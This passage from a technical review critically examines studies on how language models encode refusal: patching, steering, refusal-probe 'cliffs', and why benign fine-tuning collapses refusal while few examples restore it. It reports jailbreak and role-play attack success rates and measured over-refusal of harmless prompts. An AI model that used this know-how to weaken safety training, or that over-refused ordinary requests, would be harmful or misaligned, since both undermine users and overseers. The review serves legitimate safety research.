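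Patching can also mislead, because it mixes states from two runs and the mixture may be unlike anything the model normally computes. Even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights, as Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. They compare the field's problems to a 2009 study that scanned a dead salmon's brain and found regions that seemed to predict social emotions, because the analysis hadn't corrected for the number of tests. A patching result is more convincing if the same procedure finds nothing similar in an untrained network.

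Testing every head this way takes a separate run for each, so researchers often begin with attribution patching. This method estimates each component's effect by multiplying the difference between its two states by the gradient of $L$. It needs only two forward passes and one backward pass to cover all the components, but its estimates can be inaccurate and may even have the wrong sign. Nguyen and colleagues used it to choose five heads in each model and then patched those heads directly, so they could have missed a head whose effect was underestimated.

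### Three ways to train refusal

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the training method changes which parts of a model produce refusal. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B with three methods each, producing nine models. Plain SFT used 16,000 ordinary Alpaca prompts and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails. Reasoning-augmented SFT added reasoning written by GPT-4o about whether each request was safe. The third method, odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), trains the model to imitate a preferred answer and adds a penalty that makes the rejected answer less likely. Unlike DPO, it needs no frozen reference model.

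The table shows the share of StrongReject prompts that got a harmful answer, the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused, and the component with the largest patching effect.

| Model | Training | Harmful answers | Over-refusal | Strongest component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Before | 65.5% | 6.0% | |
| | SFT | 34.3% | 59.6% | Attention head, layer 30 |
| | Reasoning SFT | 6.7% | 42.8% | MLP, layer 31 |
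| | ORPO | 1.2% | 34.4% | MLP, layer 29 |
| Gemma | Before | 72.1% | 0.4% | |
| | SFT | 31.0% | 36.0% | MLP, layer 40 |
| | Reasoning SFT | 7.9% | 0.8% | MLP, layer 39 |
| | ORPO | 0.0% | 31.6% | MLP, layer 38 |
| Qwen | Before | 33.3% | 17.2% | |
| | SFT | 7.4% | 62.4% | MLP, layer 32 |
| | Reasoning SFT | 4.3% | 24.0% | MLP, layer 31 |
| | ORPO | 3.8% | 32.0% | MLP, layer 32 |

Plain SFT did worst on both measures in every model. ORPO gave the fewest harmful answers, and reasoning SFT left Gemma with almost no over-refusal.

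The training data varied along with the training objective, although Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a comparison in which only the objective varies. ORPO needs a rejected answer for every prompt, so they built a separate set of 11,179 prompts for it by matching their BeaverTails prompts to the original dataset. That set seems to contain no Alpaca prompts. If so, the ORPO models were trained on far more safety examples than the other models and no ordinary ones, and this difference alone could make them safer.

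Qwen may also have had a different starting point. The paper says that all three models started as base models, yet it describes Qwen3-8B as a reasoning model with a thinking mode that can be switched on or off. Qwen also refused 17.2% of harmless prompts before the researchers trained it. They probably started with a version that had already been post-trained. If so, differences between Qwen and the other two models can't be attributed to architecture alone.

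### What differed inside the models

In all three models, the refusal directions from SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from reasoning SFT. In the late layers of Gemma, the cosine similarity between the SFT and ORPO directions fell only from 0.8 to 0.72. In Qwen, the SFT and ORPO directions were longest, relative to the activations, in layers 22 to 30, while the reasoning SFT direction grew gradually through the network. Nguyen and colleagues infer that training on reasoning creates a distinct kind of refusal.

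Part of the difference may arise simply because the measured directions come from different stages of the response. After reasoning SFT, Gemma and Qwen open every answer with a block of reasoning, whether or not the request is harmful. At the end of the prompt, these models are about to start reasoning, while the SFT and ORPO models are about to refuse or comply. Llama is a useful check because it often refused direct harmful requests without a visible reasoning block, yet its reasoning SFT direction still differed from the other two.

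When Nguyen and colleagues patched the whole residual stream one layer at a time, the effects peaked in late layers in all nine models. We can learn little about refusal from this, because the state at the last position after the last layer determines the next token, so copying it must give an effect of 1 in any model and for any behaviour. The researchers also looked for important heads and MLPs only in the five layers with the largest effects, so they could have found components that produce the wording of a refusal and missed earlier ones that determine whether the model refuses.

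In Llama, the components with the largest effects depended on the training method. After SFT, one head in layer 30 had the largest effect, at −0.33, which means it worked against refusal. Its effect shrank to −0.20 with reasoning SFT and −0.15 with ORPO. After reasoning SFT, the MLP in layer 31 had an effect of +0.90. Layer 31 is Llama's last layer, so this MLP may only turn a decision made in earlier layers into the first word of the response.

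In Qwen, MLPs had the largest effects under all three methods. The strongest head in the ORPO version had an effect of +0.19, compared with +0.48 for the MLP in layer 32. After reasoning SFT, the MLP in layer 31 suppressed refusal, with an effect of −0.36. The strongest component was an MLP in eight of the nine models, but comparing a single head with an entire MLP favours the MLP. Each layer of Llama and Qwen has 32 heads, and their combined effect might be as large as that of the MLP in the same layer.

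The strangest results came from Gemma, where all the tested heads and MLPs had similar effects after SFT and ORPO, between +0.24 and +0.47. Nguyen and colleagues call this redundant encoding, but when components back each other up, each one's own effect is normally small. The effects of ten such components would add up to at least 2.4, which fits better with a chain in which each component needs the others. A fault in the patching code could also have shifted every result by a similar amount. The ranking of Gemma's components was unstable after both methods. When the researchers resampled the prompts, the new rankings correlated with the original at 0.45 on average for SFT and 0.39 for ORPO, compared with 0.93 for reasoning SFT.

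Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that concentrating refusal in attention heads leaves a model open to attacks that reframe a request, for example as role play. Llama fits this account, since it gave harmful answers to 65% of role-play attacks after SFT. Gemma doesn't fit, because its SFT version was almost as vulnerable even though its measured effects were spread evenly and its strongest component was an MLP. Qwen was more vulnerable to encoded requests, but it had that weakness before training. Patching the suspected heads during these attacks would test the explanation directly.

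### Steering and the loss of capability

To test whether strengthening refusal harms capability, the researchers added the refusal direction to the residual stream and gave the models 200 MMLU questions on algebra, law, religion, ethics and biology. Llama's accuracy on these questions fell sharply.

| Steering strength | SFT | Reasoning SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5% | 31.5% | 28.5% |
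| 5 | 16.5% | 24.5% | 11.5% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% |

Llama's score of zero out of 200 means that it had stopped giving usable answers, either because it wrote nonsense or because it refused the questions. Each question has four options, so a model that had forgotten everything and guessed would get about 50 right, and getting none right by bad luck is practically impossible. Unusable answers are a simpler explanation for the collapse than the one Nguyen and colleagues give, which is an overlap between safety and factual recall in Llama's MLPs. Comparing the probabilities of the letters A to D, instead of reading the written answer, would show whether the knowledge was still there.

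Llama also had little measurable ability before steering, so steering could not reduce it much. Guessing on 200 questions will usually score between 19% and 31%, so the ORPO version's 28.5% before steering was indistinguishable from guessing. The paper gives no MMLU score for Llama before the training, so these results can't show how much each training method reduced capability.

Gemma's accuracy hardly changed, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that its safety and capability representations are orthogonal. However, they didn't measure the angle between the two. The same steering strength can also be a much smaller push in one model than in another. Adding a vector of length 10 changes an activation of length 20 a great deal, but barely affects one of length 400. They corrected for differences in activation scale when comparing the lengths of refusal directions, but not in the steering formula.

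It is fairer to compare the models by how much safety each one gained. The table shows the share of harmful answers on 250 WildJailbreak prompts and the MMLU score, both at strengths 0 and 20. The "direction" layers are those where the refusal direction was longest relative to the activations, and the "patching" layers are those where patching had the largest effects.

| Model | Steered layers | Harmful answers | MMLU |
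|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, SFT | Direction | 43.2% → 35.2% | 52.5% → 53.0% |
| | Patching | 43.2% → 39.6% | 53.5% → 55.5% |
| Gemma, reasoning SFT | Direction | 36.0% → 17.2% | 43.0% → 42.5% |
| | Patching | 38.0% → 32.8% | 41.0% → 40.5% |
| Qwen, SFT | Direction | 32.8% → 5.6% | 59.0% → 30.0% |
| | Patching | 31.2% → 20.4% | 58.5% → 59.0% |
| Qwen, ORPO | Direction | 16.4% → 7.6% | 49.5% → 34.0% |
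| | Patching | 18.8% → 8.4% | 57.0% → 56.5% |

Qwen's SFT version lost 29 points of accuracy at strength 20, but it also became much safer than either version of Gemma. At strength 10, its rate of harmful answers fell by 17.2 points and its MMLU score rose from 59.0% to 59.5%. That is about as good as the best Gemma result, where harmful answers fell by 18.8 points with no real loss of accuracy. Gemma might also have lost much of its accuracy under a stronger intervention.

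The ORPO version of Qwen provides better evidence about the source of the damage. Steering at either set of layers left it with about 8% harmful answers, but its MMLU score was 34.0% with one set and 56.5% with the other. Since the same gain in safety can come with a large loss of capability or almost none, depending on which layers are steered, the loss can't be an unavoidable consequence of refusing more.

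Small differences in these tables mean little. At a steering strength of zero, where the intervention should change nothing, the ORPO version of Qwen scored 49.5% in one set of runs and 57.0% in the other. Nguyen and colleagues say that the code for intercepting activations can itself alter the results. In a related test on Llama at zero strength, the code made the model repeat a question instead of answering it. They also found that 18 of 256 harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance between two supposedly identical runs of one Gemma model.

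### Whether good refusal involves a three-way trade-off

Based on these experiments, Nguyen and colleagues propose a trilemma. They want refusal to be spread over many components, to leave capability intact when strengthened, and to be correctable through small local edits. According to the paper, no training method achieves all three, and improving one makes another worse.

The results from the nine models don't establish that a model gains local correctability by giving up another property, because none of the models was shown to be locally correctable. The researchers tried editing a single attention head in only three of them (Llama with SFT, and Gemma with SFT and with ORPO), and none of the edits helped. In both Gemma models the strongest component was an MLP, so a head was an unpromising place to intervene, but the researchers didn't try editing a single MLP.

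The ORPO version of Gemma comes close to meeting all three conditions. Its measured effects were evenly spread, and steering it towards refusal left its MMLU score stable. Nguyen and colleagues reject it because it refused 31.6% of harmless prompts, although they had defined the capability condition in terms of steering. Over-refusal is a fault, but steering five layers away from refusal partly corrected it, lowering the rate to 20.4% while harmful answers rose only from 3.2% to 4.0% and MMLU stayed at 45.0%. The third condition remains unmet because this correction edits five layers rather than a single component.

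After reasoning SFT, Gemma had different strengths. It refused only 0.8% of harmless prompts, and steering made it safer without lowering its MMLU score. The objection to this model is that writing out its reasoning takes more compute for every answer, but compute isn't one of the three conditions. The study shows that each of its training methods has a practical drawback, but it doesn't show that improving one property must worsen another.

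### Refusal signals that disappear before the answer

Refusal is harder to trace in reasoning models, because hundreds of tokens may separate the request from the decision to refuse. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, followed a refusal signal through that reasoning. They trained a linear probe on last-layer states from just before the answer begins, to distinguish harmful AdvBench requests that the model refused from ordinary requests that it answered. They then applied the probe at every token and called its estimated probability of refusal the refusal score.

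In several models with weak safety, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the score rose as the model reasoned about a harmful request, then levelled off about as high as in safer models. It dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which are a fixed template that closes the reasoning, and the model complied. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. Safer models such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking showed little or no drop. When the researchers cut a model's reasoning short and made it answer immediately, the drop was smaller and the model refused more often.

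Yin and colleagues conclude that the models intend to refuse and that something suppresses the intention. The probe can't fully support this, because every refused request in its training data was harmful and every answered one was harmless. A high score in the middle of the reasoning might only mean that the text is about something dangerous. The score just before the answer is more trustworthy, since the probe was trained at that position and low scores there match the models' later behavior. In ordinary chat models, harmfulness and refusal have separate directions that are clearest at different tokens. The cliff could therefore be the point where a strong harm signal fails to produce a refusal signal, rather than where an existing intention to refuse is suppressed. Under either interpretation, a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

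To find the cause of the drop, the researchers converted each attention head's output at the closing tokens into the vector that the head adds to the residual stream, then took that vector's dot product with the probe's weights. With probe weights of $(0.6, 0.8)$, for example, a head that adds $(-5, 0)$ contributes −3 to the score. This measures only a head's direct contribution, not its effects through later layers. Most heads contributed little, but a few, mainly in deeper layers, contributed strongly against refusal.

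The causal evidence came from switching off the 3% of heads with the most negative contributions, or about 31 of 1,024 heads in a model with the structure of Llama-3.1-8B. This reduced harmful answers to below 10% on both JailbreakBench and WildJailbreak. Before the removal, the two DeepSeek models had given harmful answers to between 19% and 38% of these prompts.

Setting a head's output to zero is a less precise test than copying in its state from another run, because it removes everything the head does. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that removing many heads can make a model's text collapse, and they didn't report mathematics scores or over-refusal after the removal. Some of the improvement in safety might come from a loss of ability. They studied only attention heads, so their results don't conflict with the finding that MLPs have larger effects in Qwen3-8B.

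For a practical repair, the researchers ranked the examples in a safety dataset of about 40,000 by how far the refusal score dropped before the answer, then trained on the 700 with the largest drops. The table gives results for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek models, in that order.

| Safety training | Harmful, JailbreakBench | Harmful, WildJailbreak | MMLU-Pro | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
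| None | 31.2% / 32.0% | 38.0% / 19.0% | 45.4% / 42.7% | 41.8% / 40.7% |
| All examples | 1.0% / 2.5% | 1.0% / 2.0% | 42.9% / 40.7% | 39.9% / 41.3% |
| 700 largest drops | 3.0% / 5.0% | 6.0% / 6.0% | 44.7% / 41.7% | 41.2% / 41.4% |

The smaller set gave most of the safety benefit and lowered MMLU-Pro scores by 0.7 and 1.0 points, compared with 2.5 and 2.0 for the larger set. But 700 random examples might have done as well, and none of the baselines tests this. Another reasoning model, s1.1-7B, became much safer after training on only ten examples. The smaller loss of capability may therefore come from training less rather than from the choice of examples. Neither of these tests measures long mathematical or programming problems, where safety training has done the most damage.

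### How a refusal feature can change an answer

Most of this evidence concerns small open models, but researchers at Anthropic have traced a related behaviour in one of the company's commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the model 129 two-option questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

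They traced the fall in accuracy to attention. An attention head weights earlier positions by matching a query from the current position with keys from those positions. Features that detect harm affected the keys and a refusal feature affected the query, and together they reduced attention to the correct option. Steering against the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93%.

This result supports the redirection hypothesis, since a model that had lost the answers couldn't recover them through such a small change. It also shows how refusal can lower a capability score even when no refusal appears in the output. The refusal feature acts on the same attention process that the model uses to select an answer, which is a form of entanglement. But the model answered every question correctly when the prompt contained no harmful statement, so sharing that process didn't reduce its accuracy on ordinary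 questions. Goel and colleagues ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

The score of 48.1% is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options, while a model that reliably chose the wrong answer would score near zero. Haiku may have lost access to the correct answer and guessed, or it may have withheld the answer on about half of the questions and given it on the rest. Repeating each question with the options in a different order would help distinguish these explanations.

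### The limits of tracing whole mechanisms

Tracing a few heads or one feature is far from explaining everything that safety training changed. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how neural networks work. The team now gives priority to work that can help with safety within about 18 months, partly because a complete account has proved difficult and partly because the need is more urgent now that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Nanda, Engels and colleagues had described a similar shift in their team at Google DeepMind a year earlier, from ambitious reverse-engineering to work on specific problems, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

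Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is more optimistic. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the field misread its early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in an old image model were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in a model with ordinary architectural improvements and the same size and training data. Cammarata says researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, but calls the essay a working hypothesis.

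If that is right, tracing refusal neuron by neuron should become much easier, but researchers would still have to explain how the neurons act together. In the toxicity experiments, more than half of all MLP neurons shifted slightly in the helpful direction, and knowing what each one responds to wouldn't by itself explain their combined effect. When Nguyen and colleagues and Yin and colleagues patched or removed components, they measured only the effect on refusal. To settle whether refusal shares its mechanism with mathematics, researchers would also have to patch the same components while the model solves mathematics problems.

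## Explaining why later fine-tuning weakens refusal more than knowledge

A chat model can stop refusing after a short round of harmless training that leaves most of its knowledge in place. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured both effects in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They gave some copies extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. They then fine-tuned all the weights of every version on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples for 25 steps (five epochs in batches of 20). The table shows the attack success rate on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, and the MMLU score before and after this fine-tuning.

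| Model | Extra safety examples | Attack success | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 6.2% → 75.4% | 68.6% → 55.0% |
| | 256 | 0% → 85.7% | 66.5% → 52.5% |
| | 10,000 | 0% → 59.6% | 63.1% → 47.2% |
| Qwen | None | 7.3% → 63.6% | 74.3% → 69.7% |
| | 256 | 0% → 72.4% | 74.0% → 70.9% |
| | 10,000 | 0% → 67.5% | 73.7% → 68.7% |

The contrast is clear in Qwen, where refusal collapsed but MMLU fell by only three to five points, and weaker in Llama. Guessing would give 25% on MMLU, so the Llama version with 256 safety examples lost about a third of its margin over guessing. After 5,000 Alpaca examples, all three Llama versions scored between 27% and 31% on MMLU, little better than guessing. They kept more of their easier knowledge, scoring 55% to 58% on ARC-Easy, a set of simpler school science questions where guessing would also give about 25%.

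As a control, Guo and colleagues trained separate copies on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, before fine-tuning them on the same 100 Alpaca examples. Accuracy on SciQ fell from 90.9% to 77.4% in Llama and from 96.1% to 91.4% in Qwen, which they summarise as a drop of about 10%.

The size of the safety loss also depends on the test. In the Llama version with 10,000 safety examples, the extra safety training raised the share of StrongReject prompts handled safely from 44.8% to 90.5%. Fine-tuning on the Alpaca examples then lowered it to 47.0%, leaving the model about as safe as the one Meta released. On HEx-PHI, however, the same fine-tuned model was far less safe than Meta's. A good explanation also has to allow for the models that became safer after training on mathematics or science questions.

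### Fisher information with one weight

Two of the explanations rely on Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in the weights alters a model's output probabilities. Suppose a model has a single weight θ and refuses a harmful request with probability $p = \sigma(\theta)$, where σ is the logistic function. Its Fisher information is the average squared slope of the log-probability, over the outputs the model might give:

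$$F = p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)(-p)^2 = p(1-p).$$

At θ = 0 the model refuses half the time and $F$ is 0.25. At θ = 4 it refuses 98.2% of the time and $F$ is about 0.018. Lowering θ by 0.1 reduces the refusal rate from 50% to 47.5% at θ = 0, where the position is sharp, but only from 98.2% to 98.0% at θ = 4, where it is flat.

For a small change Δθ, the KL divergence between the old and new output probabilities is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}F(\Delta\theta)^2$. A model with many weights has a Fisher matrix instead of a single number. Each eigenvector of the matrix is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue measures how sharp that direction is. If two directions have eigenvalues of 100 and 0.01, a step of length 0.1 produces a KL divergence of about 0.5 along the first and 0.00005 along the second.

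### Curvature that bends training towards sensitive directions

Springer, Lee and colleagues argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that benign fine-tuning can harm refusal because training doesn't move in a straight line. An update can start at right angles to the directions refusal depends on and then bend towards them. Without this bending, we would expect benign fine-tuning to almost never harm refusal. If refusal depended on 20 directions in a space of 8 billion weights, a random update would have only about 2.5 billionths of its squared length along them.

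The theory has three conditions. Low-rank sensitivity means that a few sharp directions account for nearly all of the Fisher matrix. Initial orthogonality means that the first fine-tuning gradient barely points along those directions. Curvature coupling means that the gradient turns towards them as the weights move.

A model with two weights, $x$ and $y$, illustrates this. Let the safety loss be $y^2$, so that only $y$ affects refusal, and let the fine-tuning loss be $-x - 2xy$. At the origin the fine-tuning gradient is $(-1, 0)$, so training initially changes only $x$ and seems not to affect safety. But as $x$ grows, the second entry of the gradient becomes $-2x$, and training increases $y$ too. The weights closely follow $(t, t^2)$, where $t$ is training time. The safety loss is then about $t^4$, so doubling the training time from $t = 0.1$ to $t = 0.2$ multiplies the loss by 16, from 0.0001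 to 0.0016.

In general, write $g$ for the fine-tuning gradient at the starting weights $\theta^*$ and $\nabla g$ for its rate of change. The path begins as

$$\theta(t) - \theta^* = -t\,g + \tfrac{t^2}{2}\,\nabla g\, g + O(t^3).$$

The first term is the straight part and the second is the bend. If the straight part has almost no component along the sensitive directions, the drift along them grows as $t^2$. The safety loss grows with the square of the drift, so Springer and colleagues conclude that it grows at least as fast as $\gamma^2 t^4$, up to a constant, where $\gamma$ measures the strength of the bend. If the first gradient already points along the sensitive directions, the drift grows as $t$ and the loss as $t^2$.

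The result applies only near the starting weights and early in training. It assumes that training follows the gradient smoothly, but real training takes finite steps on small batches. The main version also assumes that the model starts with exactly the ideal answer probabilities for every safety skill, though an appendix replaces this assumption with a weaker local condition. The loss in the theorem is a change in the probabilities of good answers, which does not necessarily rise with the attack success rate.

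The proof also has a gap. It subtracts an error term of order $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small, so the bound can fail in the early period it describes. In the two-weight example, suppose the safety loss is $(y - x^2)^2$ instead of $y^2$. The Fisher matrix at the origin is the same and all three conditions still hold, but on the path $(t, t^2)$ the loss is $(t^2 - t^2)^2 = 0$, because the safe region bends in the same way as the path. An appendix covers sensitive directions that rotate during training, but there the $t^4$ law requires γ to exceed a constant that reflects the rotation, and in this example γ doesn't. The theory therefore describes a way that benign training could damage refusal, but it doesn't prove Springer and colleagues' claim that the damage is inevitable.

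### What the experiments on curvature tested

Springer and colleagues first checked whether sensitivity was low-rank. They compressed each module's weight gradients to 4,096 numbers, estimated Fisher matrices from 100 safe answers in BeaverTails, and found that a few eigenvalues dominated. The sample size partly guarantees this result, because 100 answers can produce at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues out of 4,096. A comparison with 100 answers on another topic would show how much of the pattern is due to safety.

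They then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets. For five of these datasets, the table shows average harmfulness on AdvBench, on a scale from 1 to 5, after fine-tuning with LoRA and after fine-tuning all the weights. SamSum is a dialogue summarisation task. An earlier study chose the "selected" Alpaca examples because their gradients resemble those of harmful data.

| Training data | Qwen (LoRA / full) | Llama (LoRA / full) |
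|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| SamSum | 2.07 / 2.15 | 1.10 / 1.77 |
| 100 random GSM8K problems | 3.63 / 3.42 | 1.10 / 1.38 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.68 / 2.92 | 1.31 / 1.76 |
| 100 selected Alpaca examples | 3.15 / 3.68 | 1.18 / 3.70 |
| Harmful answers | 4.55 / 3.98 | 4.89 / 4.51 |

The paper says that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but Llama's harmfulness did not change after LoRA training on SamSum or GSM8K. This result counts against the idea that damage is unavoidable. It doesn't refute the theory, because LoRA restricts the path training can take, and the theory's conditions may not hold under that restriction.

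To predict the damage, the researchers computed an overlap score, $\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta$, from the total weight change after fine-tuning and the Fisher matrix. With full fine-tuning, harmful data and bad advice scored higher than benign data, but the scores for the selected Alpaca examples were not clearly distinguishable from those for the benign sets. With LoRA, the scores didn't track harmfulness well.

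Springer and colleagues present the score as a way to assess risk in advance, but calculating it requires the weight change, so someone has to fine-tune the model first. The score also quadruples if every weight change doubles in size, so a dataset could score highly just because it moves the weights further. Most importantly, the score doesn't test the bending or the $t^4$ curve. To test the curve, researchers could save the model after every early step and plot the safety loss against training time on logarithmic axes. A slope near 4 would support the curvature account, and a slope near 2 would suggest that the gradients overlapped from the start.

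### Sharpness near the output

Guo and colleagues propose that pretraining gives a model representations of harmful content, and safety training connects those representations to refusals. Benign fine-tuning, they argue, then disrupts this connection in the last layers but leaves the representations in place. Their account is a version of the redirection hypothesis.

They estimated Fisher matrices for each layer and type of weight matrix, using 100 prompts from their safety data and 100 SciQ questions. On average, the leading direction accounted for 49% of the sum of the top 64 eigenvalues for safety and 27% for SciQ. The comparison with SciQ is better evidence than the safety spectrum alone, but refusals resemble one another more than science answers do, which would also concentrate the gradients.

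The extra safety training made the safety directions flatter, reducing the largest eigenvalue by a factor of roughly 100 in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the middle layers became even flatter, but sharpness rose in the last few layers. Sharpness rose by a factor of 11.2 in the matrix that maps the final MLP layer's neurons back to the residual stream. In the model trained on science questions, the same measurement for SciQ rose by a factor of only 1.2.

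These numbers may partly reflect how confidently the model refuses. Guo and colleagues computed the slopes for fixed refusals instead of averaging over the answers the model might give. In the one-weight example, this gives $(1-p)^2$ instead of $p(1-p)$. Raising the refusal probability $p$ from 82% to 98.2% would cut this value by a factor of 100, and lowering $p$ to 94% would then multiply the value by 11. The sharpening could therefore be a result of weaker refusal rather than its cause. But a general loss of confidence should raise sharpness in every layer, and the middle layers became flatter. This can't be the whole explanation.

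The researchers also looked for the refusal signal in the activations using a logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer to see which tokens it favours. In the safety-trained Llama, refusal tokens overtook compliance tokens in the late layers. After fine-tuning, the refusal logit still rose, but the compliance logit rose earlier and ended higher. The refusal signal had evidently survived, but it was too weak to determine the answer.

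To test the cause, Guo and colleagues copied the residual stream at the first position of the answer from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the state after the final layer restored 96.9% of the lead that refusal tokens had held over compliance tokens. They conclude that the final layer is the dominant cause of the change but, as in other patching experiments, copying the final state should restore almost all of the lead wherever the damage arose. Copying states from earlier layers had less effect, which is more informative because it means that later layers in the fine-tuned model still weakened refusal. Replacing only the final MLP's weights with those from the safety-trained model would test the explanation more directly.

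If sharpness near the output causes the collapse, training that favours flat regions should prevent it. Guo and colleagues tried adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM), which computes each gradient at slightly altered weights. For the Llama model trained on 10,000 safety examples, attack success after 100 Alpaca examples was 59.6% with ordinary full fine-tuning, 42.1% with ASAM and 11.0% with LoRA. After 5,000 Alpaca examples, it was 49.4% with ASAM and 31.2% with LoRA.

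LoRA also protected knowledge, leaving MMLU at 65.3% after training on 100 examples, compared with 47.2% for full fine-tuning. LoRA may help simply because it changes the model less. But in *RefusalGuard* (2026), LoRA training on GSM8K still weakened refusal substantially in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though less than training on harmful data did. A method that preserves the structure of refusal in the activations reduced the damage.

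### Restoring refusal with a few examples

A few safety examples can restore refusal after benign fine-tuning weakens it. Guo and colleagues found that ten safety examples brought attack success back to 0% in models fine-tuned on 100 Alpaca examples, and that 50 were enough for models fine-tuned on 5,000. This repair did not restore the lost knowledge. In the Llama version with 10,000 safety examples, MMLU accuracy was 27.6% before the repair and 28.1% after. The same model's accuracy on BoolQ, a true-or-false reading test, fell from 66.5% to 55.8%, and Qwen's fell from 78.6% to 65.5%.

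In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) repaired models by training them for ten epochs on a single example, a question about bypassing security checks paired with a short refusal. The table shows results for three models before GSM8K training, after it, and after the repair.

| Model | Attack success on HEx-PHI | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% → 7.6% → 0.0% | 76.7% → 84.9% → 84.9% |
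| Mistral-7B | 23.6% → 29.4% → 16.4% | 28.5% → 51.5% → 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% → 14.5% → 9.1% | 70.6% → 80.9% → 80.7% |

The repair kept what the models had learned about mathematics. It also worked on GPT-4.1, a commercial model. Training on database queries had raised the success rate of attacks on that model from 0% to 12.4%. The repair used ten examples, the minimum OpenAI's service allows, and returned the rate to 0% with MMLU almost unchanged.

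Zhang and colleagues explain this by showing that the safety gradient is concentrated in a few directions. In four models, the top 20 singular values captured 86% to 95% of the gradient's energy. The gradient from one general refusal also overlapped strongly with the average gradient over a whole safety set (0.75 to 0.94, where 1 is complete overlap). One example can therefore push the weights in nearly the same directions as hundreds, probably in part because refusals use similar wording.

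Quick recovery is weaker evidence than it seems that the old mechanism survived. All three models in the table ended up safer than they were before fine-tuning, so the repair did more than restore what fine-tuning had removed. Refusal may be easy to learn for any model that can recognise a harmful request. A useful control would be to give the same few examples to a model with no safety training. If it learned to refuse just as quickly, the speed of recovery would not be evidence that earlier safety training had left anything behind.

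Neither study reports over-refusal after the repair. This matters because ten refusals were enough to make the reasoning model s1.1-7B badly over-cautious.

### Whether alignment is sharp or flat

Springer and colleagues place alignment in sharply curved directions, while Guo and colleagues find that safety training flattens them. Both can be true, because curvature can shrink while staying concentrated in the same directions. For example, if safety training changed the eigenvalues from 100, 1 and 1 to 1, 0.01 and 0.01, the leading direction would still hold 98% of the total curvature, but every direction would be 100 times flatter.

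The two studies also seem to use different starting points. Springer and colleagues measured chat models as their developers released them. Guo and colleagues found flattening after they added more safety training to what appears to be a released chat model. The models that were sharp in the first study are therefore probably the same kind that the second study began with.

Flattening still makes the $t^4$ account less convincing for this collapse. The bound on the safety loss is proportional to the curvature, so a hundredfold flattening would lower the bound by a factor of 100, and training would take about 3.2 times as long to do the same damage. Extra safety training should therefore have delayed the collapse. After 25 steps, the Llama version with 10,000 safety examples was safer than the one with none, but the version with 256 was less safe. Both Qwen versions with extra safety training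 were also less safe than the Qwen version without it.

The accounts could be combined if the weights drift from a flat region into a sharper one. The theory would then need to change, because Springer and colleagues treat changes in the Fisher matrix during training as small corrections, and an elevenfold rise within 25 steps is too large to treat that way. Measuring sharpness and refusal after every step would show which changes first.

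### Gradient conflict

A simpler explanation is gradient conflict, in which the steps that improve the new task directly increase the safety loss. Several projection methods try to prevent this by removing the conflicting part of each step. The explanation clearly fits data that include harmful examples. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025), which introduced SafeGrad, reports that the cosine similarity between the task gradient and the safety gradient stayed negative throughout training when a quarter of the data was harmful.

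There is some evidence of conflict with benign data too. *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2 on Alpaca and compared the direction that improves the task with the direction that makes the model more harmful. Their cosine similarity exceeded 0.3 in many layers and at many stages of training. Two random directions in a matrix with 16 million weights would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.00025.

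If that overlap is present at the first step, it violates the initial orthogonality that the $t^4$ account requires. Safety loss would then grow as $t^2$ from the start, even if the path did not bend. However, the overlap may reflect answering requests more than harmful content, because Alpaca's examples and harmful answers both show a model doing what the user asked.

To test gradient conflict, Guo and colleagues used two published methods to select the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. The table gives Llama's attack success rate after fine-tuning on each set.

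| Extra safety examples | Random 100 | Least conflict, first method | Least conflict, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| 10,000 | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Choosing low-conflict examples usually lowered attack success, by as much as 29 points, but it stayed above 50% in every case. A few unusual examples in the benign data therefore can't explain the whole collapse, but conflict in general still might, because even the 100 least conflicting examples may conflict. If most of Alpaca pushes a model towards compliance, the lowest-ranked examples may only push less hard. Reporting the cosine similarities for each subset would help settle this. The ranking also describes the gradients at only one point in training.

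### Similar data and small datasets

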